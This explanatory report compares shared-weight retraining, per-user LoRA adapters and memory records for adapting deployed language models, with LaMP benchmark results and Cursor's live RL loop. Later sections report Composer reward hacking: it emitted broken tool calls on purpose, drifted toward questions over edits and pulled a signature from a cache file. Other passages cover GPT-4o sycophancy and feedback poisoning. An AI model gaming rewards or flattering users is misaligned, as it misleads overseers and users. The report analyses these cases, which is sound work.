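# Adapting a deployed language model: shared weights, per-user adapters and memory compared

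## Where a deployed model can store what it learns

A language model is a program that continues text, and a deployed model answers requests from real users. Its developer trains it, first on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers, and puts a fixed copy into service. As people use that copy, they produce information that the training data lacked, such as which answers they keep, what they complain about, and how a particular customer names things. An operator who wants to improve the service with this information can store it by changing the model that everybody uses, training a small add-on for one user, or saving a note to show the model later.

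By default, a deployed model does not learn from its chats. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on the model. When the chatbot Claude seems to remember a person, the remembered facts are stored in a separate database, which the model can read much like an attached file.

### An example service

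Our example is an invented assistant for office work and programming. It has 100,000 users and runs on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). After a few weeks, its operators draw three lessons from the logs.

- One user wants short answers. She deletes the opening paragraph of nearly every reply and has twice typed "shorter".
- One company, with 200 staff on the service, has renamed an internal programming interface, the set of commands through which its programs talk to one another. The command `get_invoice` is now `fetch_invoice`. The assistant still writes the old name, and the code fails.
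- The model gives everyone a faulty code pattern. When someone asks for a web page that searches a database, the code pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the database command, so a malicious visitor can slip in commands of their own.

One lesson is a taste that concerns 1 person, another is a fact that concerns 200 people, and the third is a skill that concerns 100,000. The fact poses a separate problem because it is true for 200 users but may be false for the other 99,800, some of whom could have a working `get_invoice` of their own.

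### Weights and feedback

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the output. Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights, so people use the two words almost interchangeably. Each layer has several tables of weights, called weight matrices.

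The base model is the trained model as its developer released it, before any training on what its users do. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so for the example service the change consists of 8 billion numbers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Here it takes up about 16 gigabytes if each number takes two bytes. An operator can redeploy an old checkpoint.

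To fine-tune a model on its use, the operator needs a feedback signal, meaning anything from that use that can be turned into a training score. Examples include a thumbs-up, an edit that the user keeps, a complaint in the next message, or a score from a second model that judges the response. These signals are imperfect measures of how good a response was. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, and a user may give a poor answer a thumbs-up because it is flattering.

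Preference training fine-tunes a model on judgements about answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives it answers to copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one that a person preferred and one they rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model, without needing a separate model to score answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024), trains on single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable. Its loss function borrows from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and it moves the model toward the desirable answers and away from the undesirable ones.

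In the example service's logs, a thumbs-down on one reply is a complete training example for KTO. DPO also needs another answer to the same request and a preference between the two, which few users will give unless asked.

Some operators use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal, according to its article *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

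### Changing the shared weights

The model uses the shared weights to answer every user, so changing them changes the service for everyone. To correct the faulty database pattern this way, the operator would collect examples of the bad code and of safe code, fine-tune the model on them, test the result and replace the old checkpoint with the new one.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes such a loop at Cursor, a maker of coding software, which updates its coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust all the weights, runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if the results are good. This is the company's own description of its product.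 The pace requires heavy traffic because the signal is noisy and the method needs large batches. Even here, the model learns only between checkpoints, and its weights stay fixed while it answers.

A lesson in the shared weights has no separate location. The weights that training changes to correct the database pattern also affect everything else the model does, so new training can damage old abilities. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

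### Adding an adapter

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that an operator trains while the base model stays frozen. The usual form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. For a weight matrix W₀ in the base model, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ and adds to it entry by entry. Training changes only A and B. Implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling constant, which the short formula leaves out.

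Low rank means that the correction can vary in only a few ways. Suppose d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8. A reduces the layer's input from 4,096 numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The adapter can therefore add only a weighted sum of eight fixed patterns, the columns of B, to the layer's output. W₀ holds 16,777,216 numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that such a narrow correction can be enough because the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model are themselves close to low rank. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. They adapted models to tasks such as summarising conversations or writing database queries, each with a proper training set, so the result does not show how small an adapter can be when the only data is one person's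 history.

Training begins with B set to zero, so BA is also zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. An operator can add BA to the weights once and serve the result as an ordinary model, or keep the small matrices separate and swap them between requests.

The second arrangement allows per-user adapters, each trained on one user's data and loaded only for that user's requests. User u gets the weights W₀ + BᵤAᵤ, and all users share W₀. In the example, the operator would train on the replies that the first user shortened, and her adapter would tend to make the model's replies shorter for her alone. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that this requires a separate training run for every user, which they judge too computationally demanding for real-time updates. They are promoting an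 alternative, a second network that generates an adapter from a user's profile in a single pass, but the standard method does require a run for each user.

An adapter that the operator loads for all users counts as part of the shared weights, however small it is, because it affects every answer.

### Writing a memory record

A memory record is a piece of text or data that the service stores and can place in a later prompt without changing the model's parameters.

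1. Write. During or after a conversation, the service extracts something worth keeping, often by asking a language model to do it, and saves it: "At this company, `get_invoice` is now `fetch_invoice`."
2. Retrieve. When a new request arrives, the service searches the store for records that match it, by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and copies the best matches into the prompt.
3. Answer. The model processes the records and the request together and writes its reply.

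The model itself is unchanged, and only its input differs. If the search misses the record about `fetch_invoice`, the assistant will write the old name again, as if nobody had corrected it.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory system from a search engine over a fixed library. The search engine only has to find things, while the memory system must also decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. If the company renames its interface a second time, the store will hold two conflicting records, and the system will have to resolve the conflict.

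A service can often store the same preference either as text or in an adapter. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for organising memory and personalisation in AI agents, gives an example similar to the short-answers lesson, the line "prefers code examples over prose explanations". A user can see, correct or delete that line. An adapter trained on the same preference may produce similar replies, but it contains no sentence for her to inspect.

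The research literature uses "memory" more broadly than this report does. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to readable records, a model's original parameters and added parameters such as LoRA modules. It also includes the model's internal working state, which typically disappears when a session ends and so seldom carries lessons into later sessions.

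### Terms for judging an update

Reach is the number of users whose answers one update can change. Retraining the shared weights to remove the faulty database pattern has a reach of 100,000. A record of the new interface name has a reach of 200 because only the company's staff can retrieve it.

A gate is a test that an update must pass before it reaches users. In the cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, the test suites that run before each deployment are the gate.

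Poisoning means deliberately supplying data so that the system learns something its operator does not want. A group of coordinated accounts might give a thumbs-up to every answer that recommends a certain software package, until training makes the model recommend it to other users. NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

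Drift is a gradual, unintended change in behaviour caused by ordinary updates rather than an attacker. At Cursor, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Asking a clarifying question avoided the penalty that a risky edit might bring, so the rate of edits fell until staff noticed and changed the reward. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, also involved no attacker, but it wasn't quite drift because the change came in a single release.

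Rollback returns the system to its behaviour before an update. OpenAI began restoring the previous version of its model three days after that release was complete, and the full rollback took around 24 hours.

An operator can revoke a memory record by marking it as no longer valid but keeping it in the store. If the company goes back to `get_invoice`, the revoked record no longer appears in prompts, but an engineer can still read it to find out why last month's code used the other name.

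An audit trail is a log of which data caused each update, who approved the update and what tests it passed. For the database correction, it would list the rated answers in the training set, the engineer who approved the new checkpoint and the checkpoint's test results.

| Option | Reach of one update | Speed of update | Stored content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | All 100,000 users | One training and test cycle; about five hours at Cursor, by the account of Jackson and colleagues | New values for up to 8 billion parameters, saved as a checkpoint |
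| Per-user adapter | One user | One training run for that user; too costly in real time, according to Tan and colleagues | The small matrices A and B for each adapted weight matrix, separate from the base model |
| Memory record | Everyone whose requests can retrieve it: one user, the company's 200 staff, or all | From the next request that retrieves it, once the service has written it | Readable text or data outside the model |

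## How much each option improves personalisation

Most research on how much shared weights, per-user adapters and memory records improve personalisation uses one benchmark, LaMP (Language Model Personalization), which Alireza Salemi and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### What LaMP measures

Each LaMP example gives the model a new input from one user along with that user's earlier items, and the model has to reproduce what the user chose or wrote. In the classification tasks, it picks the paper that a researcher cited, gives a film one of 15 tags, sorts a news article into a category or predicts how many stars a reviewer gave. In the writing tasks, it produces a news headline, a title for a scholarly paper or a reworded tweet in the user's style. Most papers, including *Matryoshka Pilot* (2024), leave out one further task because it relies on private data.

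In an invented example of the rating task, a user's history contains 300 reviews with their star ratings, and the new input is the text of another of her reviews: "Does the job. The lid is stiff and the instructions are useless." Her history shows that she complains in every review but still gives five stars to anything that works, and five is the correct answer here. From the text alone, most readers would guess three, an error of two stars. The mean absolute error averages these errors over all items, so lower is better.

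For the other classification tasks, papers usually report accuracy and F1, which gives rare categories more weight. For writing tasks, they report ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the user's, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

These scores measure resemblance to what the user did, so a headline that improves on the user's own can score badly. Tan and colleagues (2025) also point out that each user in the data does only one kind of task, whereas someone at the example service might want an email, a spreadsheet formula and a bug fix in one morning. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) explains that researchers can train on some users and test on others, or train on a user's early items and test on later ones. The organisers don't release the official test answers, so *Beyond Isolated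 Behaviors* (2026) reports scores on the public validation set. Other teams choose their own groups of test users, and that choice matters a good deal.

### One adapter per user

One PEFT Per User (OPPU) is the per-user adapter method that most later papers try to beat. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and LoRA is one kind. To build OPPU, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, first trained a LoRA on the task with other users' data and merged it into the base model. They then froze the merged model and trained a separate LoRA on each test user's history.

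For a past input x and the answer y that user u gave, the second stage minimises

L = −log p(y | x; W + BᵤAᵤ)

averaged over her history. W stands for the frozen weights after the shared stage, and only Bᵤ and Aᵤ change. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the user's real answer, so the adapter learns to imitate her. Old tweets come without an input, and there the adapter simply learns to predict each next word. At the example service, a request and the shortened reply that the first user kept would make a usable pair. A bare thumbs-down would not, because the objective needs an answer to copy.

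The team used Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and picked the 100 users with the longest histories in each task. They compared the adapter with two ways of putting memory records into the prompt. One was retrieval with BM25, a standard search method that ranks records by the words they share with the request. The other was a profile of the user, written by a language model from the user's history. For both, they trained the shared model with such text in its prompts so that it would learn to use it.

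| Task and score | No personalisation | Two retrieved items | Profile | Adapter | Adapter, profile and one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, accuracy | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.797 |
| News category, accuracy | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.831 |
| Movie tag, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.598 | 0.534 | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| Product rating, mean error in stars (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
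| Headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| Scholarly title, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.510 | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.525 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.577 |

The adapter alone did clearly better than retrieving two items on product ratings, and slightly better on movie tags and scholarly titles. Retrieval did better on the other four tasks. Averaged over all seven tasks, adding retrieval to the adapter improved scores by 1.93%, and adding the adapter to retrieval improved them by 2.48%. The paper's claim that OPPU beats every baseline therefore depends largely on combining the adapter with text in the prompt.

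Some of these gains are very small. On the citation test's 123 questions, the adapter got 84 right, compared with 81 without personalisation. On 112 product reviews, the total error fell from 25 stars to 20. The paper marks both gains as statistically significant, but an operator should hesitate to choose an architecture based on a three-answer difference.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues (2024) cut each history to the 100 items least similar to the current request. On scholarly titles, retrieving one item then scored 0.475, no better than no personalisation, while the adapter scored 0.493, keeping part of its gain. Retrieval depends on a close match, whereas training can pick up a habit from items unlike the request. Even so, retrieval stayed ahead on tweets, by 0.543 to 0.528.

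### Retrieval against adapters

Seven months after OPPU, Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared retrieval with per-user adapters directly in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* and found retrieval much more effective. On average across seven LaMP datasets, retrieval improved on an unpersonalised model by 14.92%, per-user adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Adapters helped more when a user had more data, which partly explains why the results differ from those of OPPU, which used the 100 most active users.

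Those figures are for adapters trained on one person's data alone. In much of the later work, the adapter, or whatever replaces it, draws on what users have in common.

### Adapters that draw on other users

Profile-to-PEFT (Tan et al., 2025) generates an adapter in one pass from a written summary of the user and a few retrieved items. A text-embedding model turns these into a list of numbers, and a second network, the hypernetwork, converts that list into the matrices A and B for every adapted layer. During training, the frozen language model uses the generated adapter to predict the user's later items, and the hypernetwork is updated to reduce the prediction error. After training on many users, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for an OPPU training run.

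Profile-to-PEFT was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with randomly chosen users, 200 for most tasks, using LaMP and its companion benchmark of longer writing tasks, LongLaMP. Average classification accuracy was 0.505 for the base model, 0.507 with two retrieved items, 0.565 with a profile, 0.568 with OPPU and 0.580 with Profile-to-PEFT. Putting the user's whole history into the prompt scored 0.575 but took more than ten times as long to respond. On the writing tasks, average ROUGE-1 was 0.322 for Profile-to-PEFT and 0.312 for the plain profile.

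In a harder test, on people unlike anyone in the training data, putting the whole history in the prompt did slightly better on writing than Profile-to-PEFT, 0.334 against 0.326. Profile-to-PEFT still did better on classification, but shuffling the profiles cut its accuracy from 0.581 to 0.535, almost the level of the unpersonalised model. Most of the benefit came from the written summary, since the method reached 0.562 with the summary alone and only 0.538 with the retrieved items alone. An operator who already keeps good profiles should try them in the prompt before training a hypernetwork, though a profile can also make a model more flattering or narrow its suggestions.

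Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, store a prefix for each user, a short block of learned numbers that the model processes before the request as if it were text. For each request, a small network computes a second block from the user's past items, weighting each item by its relevance minus a penalty for age. A LoRA that all users share helps the model use both blocks.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, OPPU's split of users, and baselines that included BM25 retrieval, profiles, OPPU and Profile-to-PEFT. The proposed method came first or tied for first on every measure across six tasks. Its accuracy on movie tagging was 0.751, compared with 0.679 for OPPU and 0.598 for the best retrieval setting. Its mean rating error was 0.170 stars, compared with 0.218 for OPPU. It also needs about 130 times fewer parameters per user than OPPU.

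Aplaud suits users who all answer the same kinds of question. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, wanted to predict how a person would answer a survey question from the 20 to 40 answers that a typical survey holds for each respondent. They train one LoRA on everybody and decompose it into a set of input directions V, a set of output directions U and a strength Σ for each pair. Each user then gets a small matrix Cᵤ that re-mixes the shared directions, plus a rank-one correction:

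Wᵤ = W₀ + s·U(Σ + Cᵤ)Vᵀ + αᵤβᵤᵀ

Here s is a fixed scaling constant. The fuller version, Aplaud+, compresses Cᵤ further and needs less than 2% of OPPU's parameters per user. The baselines were OPPU, several shared LoRA variants, and GPT-5 with either a user profile or five retrieved past answers. With Llama-2-7B and with Mistral-7B, Aplaud+ was the most accurate method on three of the four Pew Research surveys. On the trust in science survey, it scored 0.797 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.755 for OPPU and 0.700 for GPT-5 with retrieval.

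On the General Social Survey, GPT-5 with retrieval scored 0.511, while Aplaud+ scored 0.397 on Llama-2-7B and 0.461 on Mistral-7B. GPT-5 is a far stronger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, but it does show that a stronger base model with five records can beat a weaker one with a personal adapter. Surprisingly, the best score, 0.565, came from a shared adapter on Mistral-7B with no personalisation.

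In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They extracted 32 common directions from the OPPU adapters of one group of users. Those directions accounted for 54% to 68% of other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

The paper's own method, LINEUP, therefore keeps a bank of 32 small shared adapters. It uses a user's history to select candidates from the bank and the current request to decide how to mix four of them. For each user, the service trains only a code of eight numbers, which steers a further shared correction. The OPPU adapters in the comparison have 4.19 million parameters each.

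On Llama-2-7B, with OPPU's test protocol and three runs per score, LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures. Its movie-tagging accuracy was 0.645, against 0.619 for OPPU and 0.552 for retrieval. Without the eight numbers and the correction they control, LINEUP still scored 0.634. Choosing candidates at random instead of by the user's history reduced accuracy to 0.497. Most of the value of the user's history therefore came from selecting among things the model had learned from other people.

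### Why the papers disagree

All of these papers include movie tagging, so readers can compare their scores for the same methods. "Shared training only" means the model has learned the task from many users but receives no information about the individual user.

| Paper and base model | Shared training only | Retrieval | OPPU | Profile-to-PEFT | Paper's best own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (2024), Llama-2-7B | 0.478 | 0.598 | 0.600 | – | 0.648 (OPPU, profile and one item) |
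| Tan and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-7B | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.391 | 0.442 | 0.442 (Profile-to-PEFT) |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.595 | 0.592 | 0.679 | 0.645 | 0.751 (learned prefixes) |
| Sui and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.521 | 0.645 (LINEUP) |
| *Aplaud*, Llama-2-7B | 0.621 | – | 0.634 | – | 0.659 (Aplaud+) |

Each team's own method scores highest in that team's row. Profile-to-PEFT beats OPPU in the paper that introduced Profile-to-PEFT, but loses to it in the two papers by other teams. This can happen without any cheating, because a team will spend months adjusting its own method and may run rival methods on settings from an earlier paper. A lead of one or two points therefore deserves little weight if only the method's inventors have measured it.

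The measured gain also depends on which users are tested. *Matryoshka Pilot* counts about 91 past items for the average user in the citation task, while OPPU's test users had 318. When Tan and colleagues (2025) drew users at random, OPPU's lead over shared training almost disappeared on the movie-tagging task. Most accounts at an ordinary service will resemble the random sample more closely.

Studies have often compared adapters with weak retrieval methods, and they rarely test the best versions of both in one experiment. Both papers by Tan and colleagues, and the one by Cao and colleagues, used off-the-shelf BM25. A service can also train the retriever, using the final answer's score as the training signal, as *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) does. *Less Is Personal* (2026) further refines retrieval for a frozen Qwen3.5-9B,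 but its main comparison includes eight other retrieval methods and no adapters.

Whether the model has been trained with retrieved text also matters. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports ROUGE-1 scores on Mistral-7B of 0.131 for the base model, 0.147 for retrieval, 0.219 for a LoRA shared by all users and 0.238 for OPPU. The shared training closes about four-fifths of the gap between retrieval and OPPU before the model learns anything about the individual user.

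On product ratings, OPPU beat retrieval in all five papers that tested both at full history length, though *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) found barely any difference, with an average error of 0.433 for OPPU and 0.436 for retrieval. A reviewer's generosity is a tendency across hundreds of reviews, which two or three retrieved ones can't show. The evidence on style is less consistent. Retrieval beat the adapter on tweets in the first OPPU paper, and the two were nearly level in Sui and colleagues' experiments, at 0.561 and 0.564.

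LaMP's tasks concern tastes, habits and wording. None involves a fact that recently changed, such as the name of the company's command, so these benchmark scores don't establish that retrieval is the right choice for that case. Retrieval is still the sensible choice there, because a record containing `fetch_invoice` gives the model the exact name to copy, while an adapter would have to learn it from a handful of corrections.

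### Users with little history

A new user has no history to retrieve or train on, so the service can offer only what the shared weights already do. There is less evidence about users who have just begun to build a history. With one past item per user, Sui and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.536 for OPPU on news categories, the same as shared training without personalisation. LINEUP reached 0.560, presumably because one item is enough to pick from a bank but not to train an adapter.

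Park and colleagues studied users with ten past items each. In their method, PRISP, a hypernetwork first produces a LoRA from a written description of the task, such as tagging films, without any user data. For each user, they then insert a small matrix C between the LoRA's two matrices, B and A, so the update becomes BCA. C starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the original LoRA unchanged. Training adjusts only B and C, because freezing A leaves fewer numbers to fit to ten examples.

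With only a few history items per user, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, averaged 0.297 over six LaMP tasks without personalisation, 0.332 with retrieval and a profile, 0.355 with OPPU and 0.378 with PRISP. OPPU also used retrieval and a profile, so its adapter added 0.023. With each user's full history, the adapter added 0.010, measured the same way. This runs against the idea that adapters need a lot of data, but the few-item baselines had only 50 examples from which to learn the task, and the adapter may have partly compensated for that.

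The averages also hide some poor results. In the citation task, where random guessing gets half the answers right, every method scored between 0.448 and 0.520. On tweets, plain retrieval scored 0.447 and the unpersonalised model 0.441, both better than OPPU at 0.437 and PRISP at 0.420. The profile caused OPPU's low score. Adding it to retrieval cut the score to 0.399, and training on ten tweets then raised it to 0.437.

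The user who wants short answers might leave only a few dozen edited replies after a few weeks, which is little to train on. But she has typed "shorter" twice, and one line of text can record that preference and take effect at once.

### What shared weights can do for one user

Changing the shared weights won't give her short answers unless most people want them. Suppose that 70% of users keep long replies to a certain kind of request and 30% cut them down. If nothing in the prompt tells the users apart, the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the average:

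p(y | x) = Σᵤ wᵤ pᵤ(y | x)

Here pᵤ(y | x) is the probability that user u would give answer y, and wᵤ is her share of the training examples for this request. With 100,000 equally active users, her share is 1/100,000, so her own edits barely change the result. The model will favour long replies by seven to three for every user, including her. Gains such as those Cursor measured for Composer are also averages over many users.

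Learning the average across users can still help each person a great deal. In experiments by Sui and colleagues, Llama-2-7B had a mean rating error of 1.342 stars before any training on the task. Shared training reduced it to 0.221, and private adapters reduced it only slightly further, to 0.181. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that FlanT5-base did better on LaMP after fine-tuning than the much larger FlanT5-XXL and ChatGPT did without it. Part of such a gain comes from learning what form the answer should take, which a deployed assistant has mostly learned already. The faulty database pattern is a better case for shared training, because everyone benefits from the same correction.

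Shared training can also teach a model to use whatever the prompt reveals about the user. Tan and colleagues (2024) trained their retrieval baseline to answer requests accompanied by relevant items from the user's history. Adding one retrieved item then raised movie-tagging accuracy from 0.478 to 0.587. All users share the same weights, and the personal information stays in the prompt.

### Which option gained most

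| Condition | Largest gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Shared weights | The other two options have nothing to work with |
| Ten past items, very small model | PRISP on classification and ratings; retrieval on tweets | Park and colleagues: average of 0.378 for PRISP, 0.332 for retrieval with a profile |
| 20 to 40 survey answers | Aplaud+ on three of four Pew surveys; a shared adapter on the General Social Survey | *Aplaud*: GPT-5 with retrieval won the remaining Pew survey |
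| Average over seven LaMP datasets | Retrieval with an adapter, nearly all of it from retrieval | Salemi and Zamani: 15.98% together, 14.92% for retrieval alone |
| Randomly chosen users, classification | Profile-to-PEFT, just ahead of the whole history in the prompt | Tan and colleagues (2025): 0.580 against 0.575 |
| Long history, habit spread across many items | Adapter, preferably with a profile | Tan and colleagues (2024): rating error of 0.179 alone and 0.143 in combination, against 0.214 for retrieval |
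| Long history, news categories or tweets | Retrieval, with little or nothing more from an adapter | Tan and colleagues (2024): 0.832 against 0.810 on news, 0.577 against 0.539 on tweets |
| A fact that has just changed | Probably a memory record | LaMP does not test this |

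## Updating the weights that all users share

To correct the shared weights once, an operator needs a good training set and a test. Learning from use is harder, because the operator has to turn the behaviour of thousands of people into training scores and repeat this for each new checkpoint. Cursor has published one of the few detailed accounts of a company doing this continuously.

### The update cycle

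In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust Composer's weights, and tests the new checkpoint before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues report that software in the editor records the responses and data pipelines convert them into rewards, but they don't give the full formula. The tests include CursorBench, Cursor's own set of coding tasks, and check for significant regressions, meaning abilities that have got worse. Users' responses to the released checkpoint are then used in the next cycle.

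Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and will then try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids the differences between simulation and real use, but it also means experimenting on customers.

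### Why the data must be fresh

The reason for such short cycles is easiest to see in Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, on which the company first used the technique. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

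0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses actions):

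gradient of the average reward = average of [R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction when the user accepts a suggestion and in the opposite direction when the user rejects it.

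The formula holds only if the average covers actions that the current model takes. Once an update changes the weights, the recorded actions come from a different model. Suppose one checkpoint of the example assistant begins many replies with an apology, users delete the apologies, and the next checkpoint stops apologizing. More training on the old replies would keep discouraging apologies that the model no longer makes, and those replies contain no information about the new openings.

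Data is "on-policy" when it comes from the model being trained. For Tab, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The same problem arises when an operator changes the prompt. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes MetaClaw, a research framework in which a language model turns each of an agent's failed tasks into a rule and adds it to the agent's standing instructions. The framework then trains only on data from after the change, because training on older data would penalise the agent for mistakes that the new rule already prevents.

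### How much data an update needs

Any one user's reaction is a noisy signal, and averaging removes the noise slowly. Suppose that 70% of rated replies on the example service get a thumbs-up and that a new checkpoint would raise this to 71%. With n ratings for each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The one-point gain is twice that error when n is about 17,000. If the 100,000 users make a million requests a day and rate 1% of the replies, the service gets 10,000 ratings a day. It would need more than three days to confirm the gain, even with half of all users on the new checkpoint. In five hours it would collect about 2,000 ratings.

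That calculation is for measuring a finished checkpoint, but the same noise affects every training step, which is why Cursor needs large batches. A service the size of the example should plan to update every few weeks or use a signal that most sessions produce, such as whether the user keeps the text.

### What Cursor gained

An A/B test compares results from users given the old version with results from users given the new one. In Cursor's tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%.

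The company reported these figures itself, without baseline rates, user numbers or margins of error. The first two figures also resemble what the training rewarded. They suggest that the loop improves what it rewards, but they can't show whether the code improved in ways that users didn't notice.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

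### Gaps in the reward

In reward hacking, a model learns to get a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Composer did this at least twice during live training.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then began to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. As in Tab's case, the rewards explain why. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, a broken call scores better on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below half. Each penalised failure made working calls less likely in that situation, and some of the lost probability would have gone to broken calls, even though the discarded examples didn't reinforce anything directly.

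Cursor deliberately gave Tab an option with zero reward, but Composer had one because of an oversight in its reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, the model drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A quirk in the reward kept asking more advantageous than editing, however rarely the model edited. Penalising every question would have been a poor fix because some requests are ambiguous. Staff caught the drift because they were counting edits as well as tracking the reward. An operator should also track reply length, refusals and tool errors, even if none of them is part of the training score.

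Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation just raises the score, whereas real users with work to do will object, and Cursor can treat each attempt as a bug report. Developers can sometimes detect cheating in simulation too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and instead recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. The company's automated monitoring tools helped it find such workarounds.

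The argument for live training also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. The faulty database pattern shows how a reward can fail to do this. The code runs, so users keep it, and every kept copy trains the model to write it again. Training only on users' reactions would therefore strengthen the fault that the operators want to remove. They need another source of reward, such as a security scanner, or a set of safe examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

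### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of users rewarding model behavior that was bad for them. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. According to OpenAI's first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality.

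The release combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment, in its second account, was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

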